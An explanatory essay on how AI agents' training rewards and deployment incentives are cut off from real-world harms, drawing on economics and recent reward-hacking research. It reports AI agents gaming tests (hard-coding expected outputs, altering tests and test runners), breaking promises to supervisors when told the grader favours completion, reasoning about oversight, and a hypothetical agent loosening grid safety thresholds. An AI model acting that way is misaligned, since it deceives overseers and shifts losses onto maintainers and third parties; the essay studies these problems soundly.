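# Incentive misalignment between training objectives and real-world consequences in deployed AI agents

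## What does it mean for an AI agent's decisions to be cut off from their consequences?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a browser or a user's account. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, place orders and manage records. Agents work with little supervision, so many of their choices go unreviewed, such as whether to run a slow test, which file to delete or what to tell the person who set the task. Incentives are misaligned when the losses an agent's choices can cause have little or no effect on the incentives that shape those choices. Part of the problem comes from training, where developers reward agents for a score that covers only some of what people want. The rest comes from companies using agents for speed and revenue, while a customer, a stranger or the engineer who later maintains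 the code may bear the loss.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) contrasts a language model that produces text on request with an agent that plans and acts towards an open-ended goal. In one example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, when it must ask for consent, or who pays if somebody is harmed.

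### How training attaches a score to behaviour

The developer (the company that trains the model) starts with a model that has already learned to predict text, then trains it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the actions in high-reward attempts become more likely in similar situations. After many rounds, the model mostly behaves in ways that earned high reward.

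The verifier, which some researchers call the "grader", is whatever computes the reward. It can be a suite of software tests, a second model that rates answers, or feedback from users. A verifier can only score what it has access to, so developers rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. For example, a test suite that checks a program's output on a few hundred inputs is a proxy for software that works and keeps working. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure, for instance by writing a program that returns stored test answers instead of computing them. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) introduces the danger with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food, his water and his daughter as a result.

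### Who decides, and who can lose

The deployer is the company or person that gives the agent a task, access and permissions. A third party is anyone the agent affects who neither built it nor chose to use it.

| Party | What it decides | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The next action: which command to run, which check to skip, what to report | No money and no job; later training may change its parameters |
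| Developer | The training tasks, the verifier, the reward, the release date | Sales, reputation, any damages it has to pay |
| Deployer | The task, the agent's permissions, how much human review the work gets | The value of the task, its own data, its customers, any damages it has to pay |
| Third party | Usually nothing | Money, data, privacy, time, sometimes health |

The model is on the list because it selects actions, although it owns nothing that anyone could take as compensation. The roles can overlap, since a company that trains a model and uses it in-house is both developer and deployer. If the agent wipes the company's files, the company that made the decisions also bears the loss. Cases are more difficult when the agent wipes someone else's files.

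Economists have three concepts for this kind of separation, and each picks out something different.

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. The term comes from insurance, where a householder insured against fire has a little less reason to replace the battery in the smoke alarm. It doesn't imply bad character. Moral hazard usually depends on hidden action, because an insurer that could monitor every smoke alarm could charge careless households more. A deployer is in the householder's position when it skips human review knowing that its client will bear most of the loss from an outage and cannot see how the work is done.

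An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. Factory smoke is the standard example. An AI agent that floods a small website with automated requests imposes an externality on the site's owner, who has no contract with the deployer or the developer and had no chance to bargain over the risk. The deployer and developer may know about the cost and still ignore it in their decisions, because they don't bear it.

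The principal–agent problem arises when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) whose interests differ and who knows more about what it did. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. Under a fixed wage the miner slacks, and the owner expects a profit of $1,000. If the owner instead promises $100 for a rich find and nothing otherwise, the miner gains by working hard, and expected profit rises to about $1,433. Rauba and colleagues want researchers to analyse AI agents with the same tools. Kolt also uses the theory but doubts that its usual remedies (incentive design, monitoring and enforcement) will work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions and operate at great speed and scale.

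### A running example

In this invented example, a deployer uses an agent to update the databases of online shops, and each completed update is worth 50 euros. The careful route is to make a backup and try the change on a copy first. The agent sometimes runs out of time doing this, so it completes 90% of tasks. The shortcut is to change the live database directly, which raises completion to 95% but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying records, at a cost of 100,000 euros.

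The shortcut gains 0.05 × 50 = 2.50 euros per task on average. It adds expected harm of 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 euros. Counting everybody's gains and losses, it is a terrible choice, forty times as costly as it is useful. Whether a particular decision-maker takes it depends on how much of the harm comes back to that decision-maker. Someone who cares only about their own average gain takes the shortcut when

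**Δp · V > s · q · D**

Δp is the increase in the chance of completion (0.05), and V is what a completed task is worth to the decision-maker (50 euros). q is the added chance of damage (0.001), and D is the size of the damage (100,000 euros). The cost share, s, is the fraction of the expected harm that falls on the decision-maker, from 0 to 1. With these numbers the rule becomes 2.50 > 100s, so the decision-maker takes the shortcut whenever s is below 0.025.

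Suppose the deployer's share of the cost is 2%. It gains 2.50 euros per task and expects to pay 2, so it comes out 50 cents ahead while other people bear an expected 98 euros. A share this low can arise in ordinary ways. A company has a 2% share if it would pay for all the damage, but only in the one case out of fifty in which the victim traces the cause. A company that has to pay every time but owns only 2,000 euros has the same share.

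V also differs between parties, and a party that gains less from the shortcut can be deterred by a smaller share of the cost. If the developer earns 1 euro from each completed task, for example, it gains 5 cents from the shortcut, and bearing more than 0.05% of the cost would be enough to deter it.

The rule also assumes that the decision-maker knows q, but small probabilities are hard to estimate from experience. Over 100 tasks, the shortcut produces about five extra completions and has a 90% chance of causing no accidents. A deployer that judges by its own short record will probably conclude that the shortcut works.

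When the model faces the same choice in training, the verifier gives 1 for a completed update and 0 for a failed one. Careful attempts average 0.90 and shortcut attempts average 0.95. Neither q nor D enters the calculation, so the cost share is zero, and would be zero even if the damage were 100 million euros. If the model starts out taking the shortcut in half its attempts, the average reward is 0.925. Policy gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, strengthen an action according to how far its reward exceeds the average. The shortcut is 0.025 above the average and the careful route is 0.025 below, so each round of training favors the shortcut on average, though the effect is weak and noisy.

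### Where the comparison with a careless employee fails

This looks a lot like the gold mine, where a worker gets sloppy because he collects a bonus for finished jobs while someone else pays for the breakages. The comparison is useful for predicting which way behaviour will drift, but misleading about why it drifts.

Unlike the miner, who wanted money before the owner offered any, a model at the start of reinforcement learning does not want reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward functions to change the trained system, and that people are wrong to picture it as something the system seeks. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the binning, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later works out that the button exists, it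 has no particular reason to seize it, because training never strengthened any button-seeking. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward, and did not expect reinforcement learning to produce one by default. Writing later under the forum name TurnTrout, Turner objected on the same grounds to a published analogy between reward-hacking models and people, because the people in it already want money, whereas the AI "simply starts out being updated by the reward".

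If this is right, the database agent can come to favour the shortcut without considering who bears the consequences. Because the shortcut scores 0.95 and the alternative 0.90, an algorithm that makes higher-scoring behaviour more common is enough to produce this change, even if the agent has no motive.

Several readers disagreed. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied under the essay that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore trying to complete the task, so training should select for reward-seeking over time. The two policies earn the same only if the reward matches task completion perfectly, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, answered that accidents of early training may determine what the system aims at. If reward and completion go together in the first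 examples, the system may end up aiming at completion, reward or some mixture of them. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

*2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* concedes that language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen their existing thoughts about it. Since 2022, Turner has come to see direct pursuit of reward as more likely, but still doesn't expect it to emerge spontaneously, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model that could rewrite its own reward function did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. On this account, hard-coding test answers is a different phenomenon, because the system finds an unintended way to pass the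 tests without pursuing reward itself. A commenter on the post asked how much the distinction matters in practice, given that a deployed agent presumably has no reward signal to tamper with.

For the database agent, the difference between the two kinds of system matters less at first than the debate suggests, because both take the shortcut when the verifier scores only completion. They behave differently once they pick up information about what the verifier rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from its reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One set of documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; the other set stated the reverse. Both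 copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Copies of an early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time after training on documents in which the grader favoured completion, and 24% of the time after training on those in which it favoured honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%.

That is hard to reconcile with a system that merely repeats whatever training strengthened. By late in the run, information about the grader was influencing the model's behaviour, against the developer's stated wishes. This somewhat supports Christiano's prediction. Still, the method does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further end, and the snapshots are not the product OpenAI released. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation,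 and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, also found that o3's written reasoning about rewards and oversight increased during this stage of training. In samples of real use, they confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies and 0.01% of internal coding conversations, though they warn that a model might reason this way without writing it down.

None of this evidence concerns who bears the losses from an agent's decisions. Even a model whose behavior closely follows its grader's scores has no incentive to account for the shop owner's losses unless those losses affect the scores.

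The employee comparison breaks down at the level of sanctions as well. An employee who destroys a client's records can lose pay or the job, and knows this beforehand. For an agent whose training has a cut-off date, *Two notions of a goal* points out, learning from feedback ends at deployment and only acting remains. The destroyed records change the model's later behaviour only if the developer hears about them and builds them into another round of training. (Developers may eventually release agents that keep learning on the job, which would alter this.)

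### Two gaps

A decision can be cut off from its consequences in two places. The first is in training, where the size of the gap between the reward and the harm depends on what the verifier measures. The second is between companies and the people they affect, where the gap depends on contracts, law, reputation and who can trace what. The inequality covers both gaps, but for a company the cost share s describes money it expects to lose and can plan around, whereas for a model s describes how much of the harm shows up in the score, whether or not anything in the model represents harm.

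Closing one gap does not close the other. If the developer has to pay for every destroyed database, it has a strong reason to change the reward, but until it does, an agent trained on completion alone will keep taking the shortcut. Even if the developer has trained the agent to make a backup every time, a deployer with a cost share of 1% can order the agent to skip it, and will earn an extra 1.50 euros per task, on average, if the agent obeys.

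## Why does training on an incomplete reward push costs onto what the reward leaves out?

An incomplete reward pushes a model to damage what the reward leaves out only when protecting it takes time away from the rewarded task. The database agent could spend the time it takes to make a backup on finishing the update instead. Because the reward counts finished updates and not the safety of the records, training shifts the agent's time from backups to updates. If the backup took no time, careful attempts and shortcuts would complete equally often, and training would favour neither. Economists worked out this logic for human employees in the early 1990s, and several papers since 2020 have applied it to AI.

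### What a typical agent reward omits

The verifier usually computes the score at the end of each training attempt, often called an episode, so later harm doesn't count. If an update corrupts a few records and the shop notices when it closes its accounts a month later, the attempt has already received a score of 1.

The reward also leaves out harm to third parties, because training environments rarely include third parties. A developer builds a file system, some test data and perhaps a simulated website. An agent that sends ten thousand requests to the simulated site doesn't slow down anyone's business, so there is no harm for the score to measure.

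Developers also reset the environment between attempts, because thousands of attempts have to start from the same state. The reset restores a deleted database, so the agent loses at most the reward for one attempt, the same as it would for misspelling a column name. Outside training, the deletion may be permanent, while the misspelling takes a minute to fix.

A verifier that checks only the final state cannot distinguish a careful update from a direct change to the live database when nothing goes wrong, because both leave identical tables. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, draw a related distinction between consequentialist objectives, which evaluate outcomes, and deontological ones, which evaluate actions (as when a developer trains a model to imitate what people did). They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's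 software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. These changes reduce the number of outages but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

Rare events are harder to train against, because they may not occur in a training batch even when the verifier checks for them. Suppose the developer adds a check for destroyed records and runs a batch of 500 attempts, all of which take the shortcut. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying records, the chance that none of them does is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Most such batches therefore contain no sign that the shortcut is dangerous, and training on them strengthens it.

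Ten such batches have a better than 99% chance of containing at least one failure, but the penalty must also be large enough to discourage the shortcut. If a destroyed database only turns a 1 into a 0, the shortcut's average reward drops from 0.95 to about 0.949, still far above the careful route's 0.90. The two routes earn the same average reward only if the verifier subtracts about 50 points for each destroyed database, and a penalty proportional to the euro values would be 2,000 points. A scale from 0 to 1 can't represent penalties this large. Similarly, an exam that gives zero for both a wrong answer and a blank encourages guessing. The true failure rate may also be lower in training than in use, since test databases tend to be smaller and tidier than real ones.

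### Effort moves towards what the employer can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why many employers paid a fixed wage when standard theory recommended paying for performance. They argued that most jobs combine several tasks and employers can measure only some of them. For example, critics of plans to pay teachers by test results argued at the time that teachers would drill the basic skills that appear in standardised tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

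In the model, a worker chooses an amount of effort for each task, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a personal cost C(t). The employer receives a benefit B(t) but may not observe it directly. What the employer observes is a set of signals x, which depend on effort plus random error. The wage is w = αᵀx + β, a base payment β plus a rate αᵢ for each signal. In the simplest version each signal equals the effort on one task plus noise, and the worker keeps adding effort to each task until

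**αᵢ = ∂C/∂tᵢ**

so that a little more effort costs the worker exactly what it earns. If the tasks draw on the same limited attention, a higher rate for task 1 increases t₁, which makes effort on task 2 more costly, and t₂ falls.

Now suppose the employer can measure task 1 and has no measure of task 2. The best rate for task 1 is

**α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))**

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. The double subscripts on C denote second derivatives, and C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. The denominator lowers the rate when the signal is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r). The numerator lowers it when extra effort on the measured task takes effort away from the other, which is the effect that matters here. If there is no noise, B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half,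 the best rate is 6, even though extra effort on the measured task is worth 10. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the best rate is negative. If C₁₂ is below zero, so that work on one task makes the other easier, the best rate is above 10.

In the extreme case, the worker doesn't mind how effort is divided between tasks, and the job is worthless if the unmeasured task gets none. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not their attention to detail. If the homeowner pays any extra for punctuality, the contractor will put all their effort into it, so the best contract pays a fixed wage. This result assumes that people will do a certain amount of decent work without extra pay, which economists often leave out.

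A language model starts reinforcement learning with something comparable. It has learned from text by engineers who make backups, so it will often make one itself. Rewarding only completion can gradually weaken that habit. Not training on the completion score at all would be the counterpart of a fixed wage, but developers are unlikely to accept that. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe two other tools that are easier to apply to AI agents. An employer can forbid the competing activity, as a deployer does by withholding write access to the live database. An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Similarly, a separate program might make all the backups.

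### What happens if the optimisation continues

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a designer gives a machine a partial objective and lets it run, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom study what an employer should pay. In the 2021 model, people care about L features of the world, and utility U rises with each of them. The machine's proxy objective includes only J of these features, where J is less than L. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources. Raising any feature uses some of them, and once they run out, one feature can rise only if another falls. The machine changes the state of the world bit by bit until the proxy objective is as high as it can go.

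If this process settles at some state, every feature that the objective leaves out is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower one of those features slightly, use the freed resources on a feature the objective includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled.

Driving an unmentioned feature to its minimum may be tolerable, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which it isn't. The first is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact (roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable). The second is that at least one unmentioned feature can fall low enough. When both conditions hold, optimising the proxy drives true utility below any chosen level. Without compactness, this guarantee fails for at least some partial objectives.

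Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check, based on sensitivity, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), which is the utility that feature i yields per unit of resource. The set is compact if sensitivity never increases as a feature grows and eventually approaches zero (diminishing returns), if U and C are both sums of separate terms for each feature, and if raising a feature always uses at least some minimum amount of resource. Their example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being but reward only revenue and engagement. Overall utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, and the same happens when any other pair of features is rewarded.

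An example with two features is enough to show the pattern. Suppose the database agent has ten minutes per update, which it divides between making the change and protecting the records. Each activity scores log₂ of the minutes spent on it, so doubling the time adds one point. True utility is the sum of the two scores, but the reward counts only the score for the change.

| Minutes on the change | Minutes on protection | Reward | Value of protection | True utility |
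|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 4.64 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.31 | −3.32 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.32 | −6.64 | −3.32 |

Moving the first three minutes is an improvement, because the agent was too cautious at first. Past the even split, every further shift loses more than it gains. Between the last two rows, the reward rises by about a hundredth of a point while true utility falls by more than three points. True utility has no lower limit, because the value of protection keeps dropping as its share of the time approaches zero. If the system forced the agent to spend at least half a minute on protection, utility would stop falling at 2.25, which is worse than the starting point but not catastrophic.

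Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to have the machine keep every unmentioned feature unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility. The second is to have the designer revise the objective at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the machine may do anything between revisions, and the safest choice is then to switch the machine off immediately. If the machine wastes no resources, the designer can reward whichever J features currently have the highest sensitivity and revise the list before the machine has moved far. In the table, that means rewarding the change until the split reaches five and five, then stopping. Combining the two remedies, with the most and least sensitive features in the objective at each step, leads to the best feasible state.

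The published reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, contain good objections. One reviewer noted that identifying the most sensitive features requires knowing the true utility function, and a designer who knew it could simply use it as the reward. The same reviewer objected to holding everything else constant, because if a tree is growing in the environment and the objective doesn't include its height, the machine has to keep cutting it back. These are serious problems for the paper's remedies but not for its warning, since a designer who can't list everything that matters is in exactly the position the theorem describes. Another reviewer argued that the result depends heavily on the assumption that utility rises with every feature, and that the setting is too restricted to apply directly to any real reinforcement learning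 problem. A further complaint, that the model presupposes general-purpose AI when real systems only do narrow tasks, is much weaker now that companies sell agents for open-ended work.

### Adding tools and adding capability

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model directly to AI agents. The quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, the evaluation covers K of them, and the agent divides a limited budget of effort. Each dimension has a true weight wᵢ for the principal and, if the evaluation covers it, a reward weight rᵢ. The agent behaves as if it were maximising a mixture, in which the effective weights are

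- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for one it doesn't

Here λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives behaviour, as opposed to whatever the agent has absorbed of the principal's real aims. Suppose two dimensions matter equally, w and r are both 1, and λ is 0.8. The effective weights are then 1 for the dimension the evaluation covers and 0.2 for the one it leaves out. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent spends about 9.6 of its ten minutes on the covered dimension, though an even split would be best.

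Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective to true weight the distortion index, and they propose computing it before release. In principle, a developer can do this by inspecting how its own reward model responds to each dimension, but someone must first list the dimensions and estimate what each is worth. The index also shows that effort can be distorted even on dimensions the evaluation covers. If human raters give too much weight to pleasant answers, the model will put too much effort into being pleasant, even though the evaluation also covers accuracy.

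Wang and Huang argue that each tool an agent uses adds at least one dimension on which its work can go well or badly. Many pairs of tools add another, because the agent has to pass the output of one correctly to the next. If every pair matters, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover up to 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools, but at most 10% with 100. To cover every dimension, a developer would have to increase the number of checks with the square of the number of tools, which Wang and Huang consider unsustainable.

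This is plausible as a claim about coverage, but it does not follow from Wang and Huang's model that reward hacking gets worse without bound, as they claim. With equal weights, λ at 0.8 and square-root returns, as before, the agent delivers about 75% of the best attainable value when the evaluation covers one dimension in six, and 99% when it covers one in a thousand. The loss shrinks because hardly any rewarded dimensions remain to draw effort away, and the agent divides the rest of its effort according to the principal's own weights. The stronger result would need a further assumption, for instance that developers put ever more weight on the few dimensions they can still score.

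Wang and Huang also give a weak answer to the obvious objection that a single evaluator could judge the whole job, interactions included. They reply that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback. But in their own model the agent always maximises a single weighted sum, so a score with the right weights would cause no distortion, though finding those weights is difficult. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start making their work harder to evaluate.

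For Marklund and colleagues, the danger comes from capability. They ask how much information about people's preferences a reward must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. Their baseline is the value of leaving things as they are, which an untrained agent roughly preserves because it is too incompetent to do much damage. An agent that skilfully pursues an arbitrary objective does far worse, and they count any performance below a threshold V† between these levels as catastrophic. Under their assumptions, a reward that keeps the agent above the threshold must contain at least

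**(1/p) · d(V†, v)**

bits of information. The value v is, with a small adjustment for variability, what the arbitrary objective would achieve. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. The attainability p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. When p is small, a list of a few good outcomes is little help, because the agent probably can't reach any of them, so the reward has to rank a great many alternatives correctly.

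How alarming this is depends on the inputs. With V† at 0.5, v at 0.01 and p at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical phone photograph. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure for their coding agent by assuming that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the agent would need millions or billions of them. The theorem also assumes that the agent can't infer anything about the desirability of one outcome from that of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and argue that the bound can stay just as large. Systems trained on a vast amount of human writing presumably generalise about human preferences much better than that, so the assumption about generalisation is the most open to question.

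### When an incomplete reward does little harm

The same paper contains a more hopeful theorem called Goldilocks' Law. Even a reward with very little information can produce better results than the baseline if the developer limits how hard the agent optimises. The first rows of the table above show the same effect. Developers can limit optimisation, for example, by stopping training early or penalising the model for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. Both methods also limit how useful the agent becomes, and a developer watching only the reward can't tell when training has passed the even split.

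An incomplete reward is also fairly safe when the omitted feature rises together with a rewarded one. An agent that reads the structure of a database before changing it will complete more updates and destroy fewer records, so rewarding completion also encourages some caution. Wang and Huang acknowledge that such a correlation weakens their result, though some distortion remains unless the correlation is perfect. The correlation also has to persist through training. Code that people write in good faith tends to be good if it passes tests, but the same is not guaranteed for programs a model finds by searching for anything that passes (the next section covers how often it fails). The reward also gives the agent nothing to gain by neglecting protection that uses none of the resources needed for the rewarded task, such as automatic backups that the hosting company makes every minute.

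An incomplete reward can cause serious problems even when the omission is small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards that are learned from human choices and mix up what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. In the paper's main example, even a slight mixture leads to severe misalignment once the system maximises the learned reward.

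Real training meets some of the theorems' assumptions well. Verifiers cover only part of what people want, agents work under limits on time and computation, and the algorithms shift behaviour towards higher scores. Other assumptions fit badly. Training stops long before the reward reaches its maximum, and developers revise their rewards between runs, which is a rough version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive remedy. Losses are also finite (the shop's records are worth 100,000 euros), but this mismatch matters less because a finite loss is enough to make the shortcut a bad choice. Overall, the theory is better at predicting the direction in which effort will move than the size of the shift.

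The model must also encounter the trade-off in training. If none of its practice databases offers a way to skip the backup, training cannot reinforce skipping it, and whether the deployed agent does so depends on how it generalises from other tasks. Marklund and colleagues also point out that their result is hard to apply to an agent with frozen parameters, because the agent isn't explicitly maximising the training reward at a customer's site, though it may act as if it were. It starts with the division of effort it learned in training and does not move from row to row of the table as it works.

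## What engineering choices do agents make when only the check counts?

Coding agents show most clearly how an incomplete reward affects the way an agent divides its effort. Their reward usually comes from software tests, so researchers can write more tests that the agent never sees, or ask an experienced programmer to judge the code's quality. The results partly fit the theory, but some of what looks like cheating may be lack of skill.

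### From repository snapshot to pass or fail

Much of the training material comes from past bug fixes in open-source software. A project keeps its files and a record of earlier changes in a repository. Someone who fixes a reported bug submits a patch (a set of edits). A maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, either merges the patch into the main version or sends it back with objections.

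*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team turns merged bug fixes into training exercises for Alibaba's Qwen models. Software separates each fix from the tests that came with it, returns the repository to its state before the fix, and builds an isolated computing environment around it. A script runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The team keeps the exercise only if the tests fail on the broken code and pass once the original fix is in place. The agent gets the bug report and the old code, and it can read files, run commands and make edits before the script runs the tests.

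Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes much the same arrangement in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 such repairs. One set of tests fails before the patch and should pass after it, while another set passes before the patch and should still pass. The second set gives the maintainer some protection because it catches patches that break other behaviour, provided that behaviour already has a test.

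Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, spell out how the verdict changes the model. In their training runs the model attempts each task eight times. Attempt i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0, which depends only on the final state of the repository, and the algorithm converts the reward into an advantage:

**Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + δ)**

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight attempts' rewards, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If four attempts pass and four fail, the passing ones get an advantage of about +1 and the failing ones about −1. Everything the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, so training strengthens or weakens all of it together.

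This training signal is coarse because a single pass or fail judges the whole attempt. Late in one of the runs, the average attempt took 83 turns and about 91,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Training reinforces a needless workaround in a passing attempt as strongly as the line that fixed the bug. When all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero, so a tidy patch gains nothing over an ugly one. In the last pass through that run's training tasks, 51% of tasks gave no signal because the attempts had all passed or all failed.

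The burden on the maintainer begins after the merge, when someone has to read the code, adapt it to a new requirement or find out why it fails. The score is settled long before then, since an average attempt in the same run took about 15 minutes, including tests.

Suppose the database agent from the running example writes a script for the updates, which an engineer will have to maintain. The script crashes on old records with malformed dates. The agent could work out what the dates mean, or it could add a fallback that skips unreadable records and reports success. Suppose the fallback raises the pass rate from 90% to 92%, but for one such script in 200, an engineer later spends a day tracing the missing records, at a cost of 480 euros. The gain is 0.02 × 50 = 1 euro per task, and the expected harm is 0.005 × 480 = 2.40 euros. By the rule from the first section, a decision-maker adds the fallback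 whenever its cost share is below about 42%, compared with 2.5% for changing the live database directly. Everyday sloppiness can therefore be harder to deter than recklessness, because its expected harm is a smaller multiple of its benefit.

### Tests the agent can see and tests it can't

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built a benchmark to measure how far passing tests can drift from working software. It has 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which exercises one feature. A second set, which the agent never sees, combines those features the way a real user would. The specification already requires every combination, so a program that meets it should pass both sets.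 Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

**Δ = s_val − s_test**

where s_val is the share of visible tests the program passes and s_test is the share of held-out tests.

One task is to build a database that answers queries. The visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. Agents often wrote a separate piece of code for each operation, with no shared record of which columns existed. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join.

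Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which they ran with several models. Visible scores were almost always close to the maximum. The 90th-percentile gap grew by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

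The fit is loose (R² is 0.21), and length may not be the cause. Short and long tasks have nearly the same number of visible tests on average (53 and 54), but the long ones need about nine times as much code, so they have one visible test per 844 lines, compared with one per 96 for short tasks. The gap could be growing because there are fewer tests per line of code. Either explanation is a concern for a company that reviews its agents' work mainly by running tests, since tests rarely keep pace with code.

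Reward hacking seems to explain only part of the gap, though, and limited ability the rest. Zhao and colleagues say that the database agents weren't cheating deliberately, and weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if combining features is difficult. They also added combined-feature tests to the visible set, which should have closed the gap if the agents had only lacked an incentive. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on a C compiler task and barely moved on several others.

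Deliberate exploits were rare. In one, on the compiler task, Codex produced a program that stored the expected outputs for the visible tests and compiled nothing. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program running the agent kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it selected the fake. The experiment involved no training, so a deployer can recreate the incentive just by picking the version that passes the most tests.

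Human supervision narrows the gap between visible and held-out test scores but doesn't close it. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human guidance, and which passes a standard suite of over 900 test programs. It scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures occurred because the compiler silently accepted invalid programs. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so passing it never required the compiler to report an error.

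### Shortcuts around the check

An agent can also pass without solving the task, for instance by finding the original fix or altering the tests. After closing several known loopholes, the Qwen Team had an automated reviewer label such behaviour in one model's attempts at its training tasks. The model passed 60.0% of all attempts.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate when present |
|---|---|---|
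| Searching the project's recorded history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Altering the answers the tests expect | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Altering the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Writing the patch around what the evaluator examines | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |

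Five of the seven behaviours were associated with lower success, which fits poorly with the simple explanation that agents cheat because it helps them succeed. Only retrieving an existing solution was associated with much higher success. All the correlations are weak (none is stronger than 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The Qwen Team suggests that closing the loopholes had removed the advantage of those five behaviours.

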